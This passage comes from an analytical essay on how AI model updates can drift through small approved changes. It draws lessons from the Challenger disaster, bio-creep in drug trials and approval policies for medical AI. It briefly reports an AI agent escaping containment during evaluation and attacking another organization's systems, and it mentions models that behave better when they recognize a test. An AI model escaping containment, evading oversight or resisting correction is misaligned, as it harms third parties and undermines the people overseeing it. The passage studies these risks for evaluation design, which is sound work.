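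Testing a model costs little compared with firing a booster. A reviewer can ask thousands of questions and repeat them the next day, which can be enough to detect a loss of 1.5 points. But a team can also easily test another candidate after one fails, so easy testing makes accumulated acceptance less likely only if someone counts the attempts. Suppose a candidate is really 3 points worse than the version in use, the margin allows a measured loss of up to 2 points, and the measured difference has a standard error (its typical chance error) of 1 point. The candidate will pass about 16% of the time. If the team tests five equally poor candidates and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 58%.

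Each shuttle flight endangered one crew, whereas an AI update can reach every user at once, which makes a wrong approval more harmful. Whether this reach also makes accumulated change easier to accept depends on how fast the behaviour changes. Sudden faults are hard to ignore when millions of people meet them in the same week. When the change is slow, all users adjust their prompts and expectations together and have no older version left for comparison, so acceptance becomes more likely.

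Finally, a model may recognize a test and behave better in it than in ordinary use, which an O-ring could not do. The reviewer then learns little from repeated passes, and even a comparison with a fixed baseline can miss a change that appears only in use. This makes accumulated acceptance more likely, and the shuttle's history suggests no remedy.

### Rival accounts of how safe systems fail

Vaughan's account concerns how people interpret warnings, but the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained drift without any change in interpretation. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured work as movement within three boundaries. The organization fails economically beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and people lose control of the hazard beyond the third. Workers constantly try small variations in how they work, which he compared to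 the random motion of gas molecules. Management's demand for efficiency and the workers' own wish to save effort push these variations away from the first two boundaries and so towards the third.

He thought that systems with several layers of protection were especially prone to this, because a breach of one layer has no visible effect. A ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987 after separate departments and companies had made decisions about its design, cargo, passengers, harbours and timetable. Each was trying to cut its own costs, and none could see how its decisions depended on those made by the others.

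For AI updates, Rasmussen's model predicts that qualities that bring in no money will get worse while speed and cost improve, and that one safeguard will weaken where another hides the loss. Anthropic's harmless response rates fit the second prediction, since Fable 5.1 scored lower than Fable 5 only when both ran without a system prompt. The figures don't show that the stronger outer safeguard caused the inner one to weaken, but they are a reason to test each safeguard with the others switched off. Rasmussen was sceptical of wider safety margins, because people adapt and use them up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it.

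In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described disasters that contain no significant error. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains the theory through his main example, Three Mile Island. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system, the backup valves happened to be closed, a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown they were closed, and a relief valve malfunctioned while its indicator gave a false reading. Any of these faults alone would have been routine. Perrow expected such accidents in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in many unfamiliar ways, and tightly coupled, meaning that effects spread too quickly for people to intervene. He did not classify the Challenger disaster as an accident of this kind.

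On this view, AI accidents will come from combinations of changes that each deserved approval. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which combined several apparently beneficial changes, is close to an example. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. A product with 10 separately updated parts has 45 pairs that might interact, and one with 20 has 190. Reviewers therefore need to test the whole product, and should not expect any measure to decline slowly before an accident. But the prediction is hard to make precise. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticizes Perrow's theory and its best-known rival for ambiguity about key concepts, and there is no agreed way to measure how tightly coupled an AI product is.

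Sidney Dekker's theory of drift into failure is closer to Vaughan's account. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* argues that drift makes up a large part of the remaining risk in aviation, which is otherwise very safe, and that models that look for broken parts explain drift badly. DEMM's *Extending maintenance intervals*, an article for New Zealand industry, explains that in Dekker's theory scarcity and competition produce a series of small steps, none of them a monumentally bad decision, and that an investigator has to understand why each step made sense at the time. Dekker's example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after threads wore away in the mechanism that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed insufficient lubrication. It listed the airline's extended lubrication interval and the Federal Aviation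 Administration's approval of that interval as contributing factors.

The regulator had agreed to the longer interval, so the extension broke no rule. An AI company could drift in the same way by running its full evaluation suite before every release, then before every second one, then once a quarter. Each step would have a sensible justification, such as a long run of clean results. Dekker's account is therefore a reason for reviewers to look for changes in the review itself, which a table of model scores would not show.

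Downer's own theory is the least encouraging. In 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 flown by Aloha Airlines, and a flight attendant was killed. Engineers had believed that cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and that metal straps would confine any tear to a small area. Boeing had pressurized and depressurized a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the planned life, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, well bonded and kept in a dry laboratory, while the aircraft was 19 years old, imperfectly bonded and based in the salt air of Hawaii. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined into one long crack, which the straps could not stop.

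Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one that follows from a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. He argues that before such an accident, warnings may look no different from the ordinary problems of a working system, so engineers may have had nothing to ignore or normalize. This directly challenges Vaughan's approach, although Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, have organizational causes. His account fits the O-rings poorly, since an engineer had called the joint design unacceptable years before the shuttle flew.

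Applied to AI, Downer's argument predicts failures under conditions that no test included, even when scores have held steady compared with every earlier version. A test could leave out the condition that matters, as Kaplan's small model illustrates: its harmful training showed only when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. Because copies of a system share the flaw, Downer expects such failures to recur until someone finds the cause, which makes the first incident unusually valuable. He also expects them more often in highly innovative systems. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, were slow to adopt composite materials because they would have lost the benefit of decades of experience with aluminium.

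This gives small updates an advantage that Vaughan's account tends to obscure. Some of what people learned from using a version heavily still applies after a small update, while much less applies after a complete redesign. The danger is that reviewers will keep giving that experience full weight after many small changes have made it out of date.

### Telling normalization from learning

An organization may relax a rule because it has learned that the rule was too strict, so not every relaxation is normalization of deviance. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an overview of these theories, quotes Dekker's remark that as many departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. It also quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says drift is usually "a drift to success", as people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Investigators who start from an accident will nearly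 always find earlier departures, but they would probably have found them even if no accident had happened. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in each of the five industries it covered, but the same problem arises if nobody counted similar departures at organizations that stayed safe.

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the dates of AI companies' policy changes with the dates of other events. If a company is learning, its changes should follow new safety information, and if it is normalizing deviance, they should follow competitors' moves. They also expect normalization to make the wording of policies more permissive over time. The comparison is useful, but dates alone will do little to distinguish learning from normalization. If rivals release a model every two weeks, every policy change falls within a week of some release. A company's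 own new model may also bring new safety data and commercial pressure on the same day. Barkett and colleagues also suggest reading departing safety staff's public statements alongside the policies, which could add detail, though people who resign in protest are not a representative sample.

What reviewers wrote down, and what they did after a surprise, is more informative than timing.

| In the release records | Suggests learning | Suggests normalization |
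|---|---|---|
| Reason for a looser limit | New tests that could have shown harm | Earlier approvals without trouble |
| Conditions attached | A stated result that would restore the old limit | None |
| After a failed prediction | Releases stop or the limit tightens | A new explanation, and releases continue |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | New tests for it | An existing category absorbs it |
| Many revisions together | Some limits tighten and others loosen | Nearly all loosen |

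The third row is the most telling, because the response to a failed prediction shows whether the safety argument ever constrained anyone's decisions. By this standard, NASA was normalizing deviance by the summer of 1985, when the prediction for the nozzle joint failed, Mulloy offered a new explanation, and the flights continued.

A reviewer can ask the same questions about surprises at AI developers. Barkett and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during evaluation and compromised another organization's working systems. If OpenAI were learning from the incident, it would set specific new conditions for running such evaluations and postpone tests when a team could not meet them. Anthropic's move from a "very low" to a "low" risk rating is harder to classify, because the company acted on new safety information, which is a sign of learning, but still released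 the model. The next few system cards will be better evidence, since they will show whether the company still treats "low" as a deterioration that needs explaining.

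## Choosing what a new version is compared with

Drug regulators faced series of products, each nearly as good as the last, long before AI companies did. When a serious illness already has an effective treatment, researchers can't ethically give trial patients a placebo, so they compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, which can make a slightly lower cure rate acceptable. The trial then only has to show non-inferiority, meaning the new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) explains how researchers set the margin and what can go wrong when one such trial follows another.

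### What a non-inferiority test has to prove

A trial only estimates the difference between two drugs, and chance can push the estimate either way. Researchers therefore calculate the range of true differences that would fit the result. They declare the new drug non-inferior only if even the worst value in that range lies within the margin, so the drug fails the test if the trial is inconclusive.

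Reviewers of AI updates can easily approve a version because nobody has found a significant loss. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that was slightly worse than allowed on one of 32 groups of 512 test questions. A reviewer who released the update unless the tests proved harm would have released it in 99.7% of trials. Requiring proof of non-inferiority on every group cut this to 2.6%. The first rule also rewards poor testing, since a smaller test is less likely to prove harm.

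The width of the margin matters as much as the direction of proof. Fleming calculates that if an existing antibiotic cures 80% of patients, a new drug that cures only 70% has an 18% chance of passing a 300-patient trial with a 15-point margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a 10-point margin, which would have required 672 patients if the two drugs were equally good, but many companies preferred the smaller trials.

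Regulators try to base the margin on something outside the trial. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, their guidance sets two limits and applies the stricter one. The new drug should keep at least half of the old one's benefit over a placebo and lose no more of that benefit than doctors would find acceptable.

### How a chain of trials loses the benefit

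Bio-creep is the gradual decline that results when each new product has to be only "not much worse" than the last one approved. Fleming illustrates it with drugs for patients who have a fever, too few white blood cells and a possible fungal infection. Regulators approved the first drug in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. The second drug matched it, and both succeeded in 49% of patients. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the second, and the true gap could have been as large as 12 percentage points. An FDA committee judged this evidence inadequate in 2001. If the margin for "not much worse" had been 15 points, voriconazole would have passed and could have become the standard for judging the fourth drug.

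How often this happens depends on where the new products come from. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials in which each new drug had to keep half the benefit of the current standard. When each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, at most 6% of the chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in most settings 1% or fewer did. Chains went wrong more often when the share of patients who could benefit shrank over time, and those that did tended to begin with a trial that had overstated the first drug's benefit.

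In most of these simulations, new drugs came from a pool whose average quality never changed. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also let the average follow the current standard, as if companies were making slightly weaker imitations of whatever was on the market. In one setting, where fewer patients could benefit with each trial, no chain had approved an ineffective drug when the pool was fixed, but 23.3% did when the average followed the standard. AI updates resemble the imitations more than the fixed pool, because developers usually build a new version from the current one.

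### Policies for approving updates to medical AI

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of medical AI software update their products under a protocol agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked which approval rule such a protocol should contain. They considered software that gives a yes-or-no diagnosis and is scored on sensitivity, the share of ill people it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. In their scheme, an update is acceptable compared with a reference version if it is better on at least one score and not worse by more than a set margin on the other.

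The Reset policy compares each candidate with the last approved version, so it is a form of previous-version review. The Baseline policy compares every candidate with the first version, which serves as a fixed baseline. A third policy, BAC, requires each candidate to be acceptable when compared with every version approved so far. BAC stands for "bad approval count", where a bad approval is the approval of a version that is unacceptable when compared with at least one earlier approved version.

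BAC also limits how often chance may cause a bad approval. Any test will sometimes pass a candidate that should fail, and alpha is the probability allowed for this error. A reviewer who runs many tests at the usual 5% will eventually make mistakes, so BAC limits the total alpha across candidates. In the simulations, the total within a moving window of 15 rounds could not exceed 0.2, which is about 1.3% each if 15 candidates share it equally. A candidate's share becomes available again when the candidate drops out of the window.

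Alpha-spending similarly limits the chance of wrongly approving a candidate, but across repeated tests of the same one. A developer may let a candidate wait for several rounds while new patient data arrive, and reviewers can test it again each time. If every test allowed the full chance of error, a bad candidate would be more likely to pass by luck at some point. Reviewers therefore decide beforehand how to divide that chance among the tests.

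Gate-keeping lets a reviewer compare a candidate with many older versions without dividing the budget further. The reviewer starts with the oldest approved version, moves on to the next, and stops at the first failure. To be approved, a bad candidate must pass a comparison with at least one version next to which it is unacceptable. The chance of passing that comparison by mistake is at most alpha, however many other comparisons there are.

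By the same reasoning, Zhang and colleagues could test 32 groups of questions without dividing alpha, because the update had to pass on all of them. A team that keeps submitting new candidates until one passes must divide alpha among the candidates. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 100 harmful candidates, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials when each was tested at the full alpha of 5%, and in 3.0% when the 5% was divided among them.

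A fourth policy, BABR (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios"), gives developers more alpha each time a new version is shown to be better than the current benchmark and replaces it. Feng and colleagues reward new benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable when compared with the other.

### The largest loss each policy permits

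Suppose every test gives the right answer, so only the choice of reference matters. Let *s*₀ be the first version's true score on some measure, *s*ₖ the score after *k* approvals, and *e* the margin. Under Reset, losses add up as in the earlier eight-release example, and *s*₀ − *s*ₖ can reach *ke*. Requiring an improvement on one measure gives little protection, because a tiny improvement is enough. If the developer alternates which of the two measures improves, both can fall by almost *ke*/2. With a 5-point margin, each score could fall by nearly 25 points after ten approvals.

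Under Baseline, no approved version can score more than *e* below the first (sₖ ≥ s₀ − *e*), however many updates have been approved. But the first version may be poor by later standards. If the sixth version scores 10 points higher than the first, the seventh can score up to 10 + *e* points lower than the sixth and still be approved.

BAC includes all approved versions in the comparison, so the best of them sets the limit:

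sₖ ≥ max(s₀, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁) − e

| Policy | Largest loss against the first version | Largest loss against the best approved version |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | *k* × *e* | *k* × *e* |
| Baseline | *e* | *e* plus everything gained since the first version |
| BAC | *e* | *e* |

BAC thus keeps Baseline's protection and also protects later gains. Developers can use the margin only once. If a version is already *e* below the best one, its successors may not score any lower until a new version has recovered some of the loss. The current version always meets this condition, so the rule never requires a score that no version has reached.

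### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues tested the policies on simulated classifiers, with 50 runs of each scenario and a 5-point margin on both scores. In the first scenario, the developer proposed gradually worse versions for 200 rounds. Each version lost 2.5 points on one score and gained 1.25 on the other, and the losing score alternated, so both scores fell by 1.25 points every two versions. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds until round 100.

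| Policy | Gradual decline: final specificity / sensitivity | Updates approved | Rise, then alternating falls and rises: final specificity / sensitivity | Updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.7% / 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% / 69.7% | 0 |
| Reset | 71.9% / 71.5% | 8.9 | 80.1% / 80.1% | 2.7 |
| Baseline | 77.8% / 77.9% | 1.2 | 74.9% / 74.9% | 42.4 |
| BAC | 78.1% / 77.8% | 1.0 | 79.9% / 79.9% | 1.9 |
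| BABR | 78.2% / 77.7% | 0.9 | 79.9% / 79.9% | 1.9 |

Under gradual decline, Reset lost about 7 points on both scores, more than the margin meant to limit the loss. The other policies stopped after about one approval and stayed within roughly a point of the first version. A plain fixed baseline worked nearly as well here as the more complicated rules.

Baseline did badly in the second scenario. The first version was so weak that almost any later update could beat it, so reviewers following Baseline approved 42 updates, including many that undid earlier progress. Their last version kept only about half of the gain that BAC preserved. The final score depends partly on when in the cycle the simulation stopped, but average specificity over the whole run was also lower under Baseline (76.5%) than under BAC (78.6%).

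Reset performed best in that scenario. The two scores ended level under every policy, which suggests that they rose and fell together. If so, a declining proposal improved neither score, and Reset rejected it because it requires every update to improve on the current version in some way. A reviewer who asks only whether a new version is "not much worse" lacks this protection, so the result provides little support for ordinary previous-version review.

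*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) uses two references to judge changes that AI agents propose to their own prompts, memory or tools. A change must bring a worthwhile improvement over the current version on at least one main objective. It must also not be much worse than a fixed reference version on a list of protected capabilities. These requirements would stop the decline in the first scenario. But if a protected capability improves after the reference was chosen, a later update could lose the improvement and still pass, as under Baseline. Also comparing each update with the best approved version on each protected capability would prevent this. Lonkar has tested the framework only in a statistical simulation, without a working agent.

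### Slower approvals and changing conditions

Stricter comparison delays good updates. In a scenario where every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, average specificity over 20 rounds was 75.3% under BAC, 77.0% under Reset, and 79.0% if reviewers approved every update immediately. All three ended at about 80%. When the developer retrained on more and more data, the averages were 85.8%, 87.9% and 92.8%. Most of the reduction in this second scenario came from testing the updates at all, and switching from Reset to BAC lowered the average by only about 2 more points.

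Proving non-inferiority also takes a lot of data. With the general formula that Zhang and colleagues use, a reviewer who allows a 5% error and a 2-point margin needs about 15,000 questions to approve an update that scores the same as the old version. Methods that make more assumptions need fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test images per digit for the final check. No update passed, even though some had higher average accuracy than the version in use.

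BAC's guarantee covers a limited period. It allows an average of 0.2 bad approvals per window, so 200 rounds, or about 13 windows, could include two or three. An endless window would not solve the problem, because each test would permanently use up part of the budget, and eventually hardly any update could pass. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles the updates in between. They don't specify what the experts should examine. At the pace of AI releases, dozens of versions would also go through in two years.

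The guarantee fails altogether if the relative merits of versions keep changing. In one scenario, every proposal was worse than the current version on average, but the scores rose and fell in waves, so some proposals looked better at particular moments. BAC ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% if the developer had never updated. The difference was smaller when averaged over the run, at 68.7% with BAC and 71.1% without updates.

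Keeping the old version is also risky when conditions change. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, trained a model to predict star ratings from Yelp reviews written in January 2008, then tested it on later reviews without updating it. Over about a decade of reviews, its average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Feng proposes a method that runs several approval strategies side by side, from cautious to permissive, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The method can also refer a case to a human expert instead of making a prediction, for a fixed penalty.

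If conditions change by no more than a known amount at each step, the average loss stays below that level of loss plus a margin. But the method handles only one measure and needs correct answers for a representative sample of cases.

Relative comparisons can also hide a failure that both options share. Fleming imagines a trial comparing a new antibiotic with vancomycin in a place where bacteria have become resistant to vancomycin. The two drugs may appear equally effective because neither works. Similarly, if attackers discover a technique that defeats both the old and new versions of a model, the new version will pass any comparison between them. An absolute floor would expose the problem if the test questions included the new technique. Reviewers should also rerun the fixed baseline on current attacks instead of relying on its old scores.

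### From diagnostic accuracy to dispositions

Some dispositions fit the medical scheme almost exactly. For example, a model sorts requests into those it refuses and those it answers, so the share of dangerous requests it refuses corresponds to sensitivity, and the share of harmless requests it answers corresponds to specificity. Reviewers need both measures, because a model can raise its sensitivity by refusing more requests of every kind, or its specificity by refusing fewer.

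The medical rule for margins works poorly for AI updates. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and would have refused 5% without safety training, keeping half the benefit would let an update lower the refusal rate to 50%. Reviewers need to set the margin by judging how much additional harm is acceptable.

For other dispositions, neither more nor less is always better. Cursor's coding model asked too many clarifying questions for a while, but never asking any would also be a fault. The reviewer needs a two-sided margin for these dispositions, which limits movement both up and down. If each new version must stay within *e* of every approved version, no two approved versions can differ by more than *e*, whereas comparing only with the first version lets two later versions differ by up to 2*e*. An intended change larger than the margin then requires re-basing.

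Reviewers can eventually check medical software against a diagnosis, but they usually rely on a judge model to score an AI model's disposition. An update may raise that score just by changing the style of the model's answers. Lonkar therefore has the reviewer check the judge against a separate reference procedure, such as human graders, for each new candidate. The same judge also has to score every version in a comparison. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, each of five switches to a newer judge model changed how severely essays were marked.

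A test that cannot detect a bad disposition will pass every version. *Through the looking glass* defines assay sensitivity as the ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one, and explains that a non-inferiority trial has no internal check on it. The European Medicines Agency recommends adding a placebo group where possible. Reviewers of AI updates can do the equivalent without an ethical problem by including a model trained to misbehave and checking that it fails.

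Dilution can also hide a difference. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of falsely finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Outer filters similarly hide a difference between two models when they catch the harmful requests that would have revealed it, which is another reason to compare the models with the filters off.

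BAC also assumes new data for every test, but AI developers tend to reuse an evaluation suite and learn from each result how to pass the next time, even if they don't mean to. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) proposes telling the developer only whether a candidate passed. Even then, depending on the results so far, the developer could submit any of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 different candidates over eight tests. Sharing the 5% budget equally among them would leave each with 0.02%, so few would be approved. The paper therefore proposes that when a candidate passes, its share goes to those that follow. The procedure also takes into account that successive versions tend to be similar.

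A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours would accumulate more than 1,700 versions in a year, too many to compare each new one with all the others. The loss bound depends only on the best approved version on each measure, so a suite with 20 measures needs at most 20 old versions, and usually fewer because one version may lead on several. The reviewer would add the first version and the current one, the latter mainly to find the cause of any change. Some of the versions that appear best will have scored well partly by luck, so the reviewer should retest them alongside each candidate.

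All these versions should answer the same questions in one session. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* takes this approach to finding out how short a course of treatment can be, testing all the durations in a single trial. This avoids bio-creep because no duration becomes the new standard along the way. Keeping the questions fixed is not enough to avoid it. *RADE* recommends a persistent set of test questions, but its measure of drift still compares only consecutive versions. If a provider has withdrawn an old version, reviewers can use that version's stored answers to the old questions, but they cannot find out how it would have answered new ones.

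## Setting a limit on total change and deciding when to move it

A fixed baseline helps only if someone has decided in advance how far a model may move from it. The margin applies to a single comparison, so reviewers also need a total allowance, which is the largest loss since the baseline that they will accept on a measure, however many updates it took. The medical simulations used one 5-point figure for both purposes. For a product with frequent updates, it makes sense to have a small margin that catches sudden faults and an allowance large enough for chance variation and a few deliberate trade-offs.

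### Floors and allowances

Reviewers need both an allowance and a floor, because the two limits behave differently when the tests or the baseline change. Until then they are equivalent. An allowance of 5 points below a baseline of 92 is a floor of 87. If the team writes harder test questions, every score drops, and a floor of 87 may stop a model that is no worse than before. The allowance still works if the reviewer reruns the baseline on the new questions. If the company re-bases, the allowance moves with the new baseline, but the floor stays at 87.

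A limit in percentage points can mislead when failures are rare. If a model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests loses 5 points, it will help with twice as many of them. If it starts at 99.5%, the same loss makes it help with eleven times as many. For such measures, reviewers can limit the failure rate to a multiple of the baseline's, such as one and a half times.

A company can also limit how much change accumulates before a model needs a full assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), part of its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had two triggers for a full assessment, both measured from the last model that had received one. The first was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which expresses better performance as the extra training computation needed to achieve it. The second was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.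 Three releases that each raised effective compute by half would have stayed below the first trigger (1.5³ ≈ 3.4), but a fourth would have crossed it (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). The count restarted after each full assessment, so the rule limited how much a model could change between full assessments but not how much it could change in total.

### An example with three traits

Suppose a company measures how often its model refuses dangerous requests, answers harmless ones, and accepts correction. Each rate may change by up to 2 points in a single update and by up to 5 points across all updates.

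| Candidate | Refuses dangerous requests | Answers harmless requests | Accepts correction | Average | Loss on correction since version in use | Loss on correction since baseline | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.0 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 91.7 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 94.6 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Release |
| 2 | 94.9 | 91.8 | 89.6 | 92.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Release |
| 3 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 88.5 | 92.1 | 1.1 | 3.5 | Release |
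| 4 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 87.4 | 92.3 | 1.1 | 4.6 | Release |
| 5 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 86.2 | 92.3 | 1.2 | 5.8 | Stop |
| 6 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 92.8 | Gain of 0.9 | 3.7 | Release |

All six candidates stay within their margins. The fifth loses only 1.2 points on accepting correction, but this brings the total loss to 5.8, so the reviewers reject it and version 4 stays in use. The team looks for the cause and produces a sixth candidate, which the reviewers again compare with version 4. It recovers some of the loss and keeps most of the gain on harmless requests.

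A single limit on the average would have missed the problem, because the average never falls. By the fifth candidate, the model resists correction about 6 more times in 100, but the average hides this because the model also answers 8 more harmless requests in 100. With separate limits, a gain on one trait cannot offset a loss on another. The company may want to accept that tradeoff, but then someone has to propose and defend it.

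The example treats the scores as exact. If the measured total loss has a standard error of 0.5 points, the true loss at the fourth release could plausibly be as high as 5.4 points. Reviewers who require proof that the loss is within the allowance, as in a non-inferiority trial, would stop one release earlier.

### Moving the baseline on purpose

The baseline model answered 88% of harmless requests, and version 6 answers 96%. If the company wanted this improvement, the old baseline no longer protects it, since later versions could gradually fall to 83% without exceeding the allowance. This is a good reason to re-base, but only for this trait. If reviewers made version 6 the baseline for every trait, the comparison would no longer count the 3.7 points already lost on accepting correction. The score for accepting correction could then fall to 83.3, 8.7 points below where it started.

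Each re-basing that carries a loss forward renews the allowance. If the allowance is *A*, the total loss can reach (*r* + 1) × *A* after *r* such re-basings, so two of them turn a 5-point limit into a 15-point one. Losses add up as they do with accumulated margins, only more slowly, so re-basing should not change the floors.

A re-basing procedure could have five steps:

1. The team names the change it wants, including the trait, the direction and the expected size.
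2. It justifies the change by citing a passage in the company's written statement of intended behaviour.
3. Reviewers run the old and new baselines side by side on the same questions and report every trait, including those that nobody meant to change.
4. The company records who approved the re-basing, for what reasons, and who disagreed.
5. Engineers keep the old baseline runnable, with its system prompt and tools, so that reviewers can include it in every later re-basing.

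Teams are most tempted to re-base just after the limit has stopped a release. The fifth candidate's team could argue that the original model accepted correction too readily. That may be true, but a reviewer should ask why nobody said so before the candidate failed, and someone outside the team should have to approve any re-basing.

### When the statement of intended behaviour changes

The second step works only if the written statement is more stable than the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October the company reorganized it around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that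 models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The company also changed some default behaviours and dropped much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

The revision was probably modest in substance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Still, a model's compliance with the Spec could have changed that day even if the model had not. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully meet the new version.

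A reviewer should therefore record which edition of the statement justified a re-basing, and check whether the relevant passage has changed since the previous re-basing. Deleted passages need the most attention, because once a company removes a rule, behaviour that used to break it no longer counts as a departure. If the company also rewrites the statement to fit what its models already do, the model and the statement can drift together and still seem to match.

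### How Anthropic revised its own limit

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 and revised eight times by July 2026, shows how this can happen to a limit on risk. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It had to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below that threshold. If the required security was not ready, it had to pause the training of equally or more capable models. These rules put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, whereas on the eve of the Challenger launch it had fallen on those who wanted to wait.

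A footnote weakened this commitment. If a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, though it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces this exception to the policy's first version, which allowed one only in an "extreme emergency".

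Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans still include existing protections, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it is clearly in the lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them.

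Four more versions followed in less than five months. The table summarizes the main changes in each, based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The last column is an assessment of their effect.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Doubles the interval between full assessments to six months; adds a threshold for AI research | Mixed |
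| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that security must stop | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the general commitment to pause; introduces public risk reports and safety goals | Looser, with more disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold; states that the company remains free to pause | Little change |
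| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; restricts who sees unredacted reports; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

One change made the weapons threshold easier to reach, and another made it harder. Version 3.0 covered weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while the current text covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. But a model previously met the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team, and now it must be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

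The research threshold shows how clarifications can add up. In version 2.2, the lower of two thresholds was the ability to do all the work of one entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept the higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

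Version 3.1 then specified that capabilities must advance twice as fast, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would otherwise have fallen to half its former pace and AI doubled it, the pace would be unchanged and the model would not have crossed the threshold. A model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

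Anthropic reasonably defends the latest change by arguing that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and a constant pace is not acceleration. It had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the old threshold. But between versions 2.2 and 3.4, the lowest research threshold rose from replacing one junior researcher to replacing the whole research staff. The changelog describes the steps one at a time. Anthropic's policy page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which had changed the most.

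### The dispute over version 3.0

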